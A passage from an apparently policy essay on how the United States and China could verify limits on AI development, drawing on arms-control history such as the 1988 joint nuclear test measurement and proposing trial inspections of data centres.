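Beijing has grounds for doubt too. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, and in 2002 it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In 2018 it left the nuclear agreement with Iran while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

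No treaty in the table created a force to make governments comply. A government that caught another cheating could protest, impose sanctions or leave the treaty, but leaving is a weak threat if the cheat is already far ahead. With AI, it could also stop selling chips to the cheat or, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, sabotage the project. But the United States already keeps its best chips from China, so it has few sales left to cut off. It could gain more leverage by selling China better chips on the condition that sales would stop if China cheated, although China might use those chips to catch up.

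Governments can also develop the checks before they agree on any limits. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that capped the size of underground nuclear tests, but the United States delayed ratifying it, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a blast at its test site with their own instruments, and the treaty came into force in 1990. The United States and China could run a similar trial at one data centre in each country, to find out whether inspectors can tell what the chips are doing without learning how the models work.
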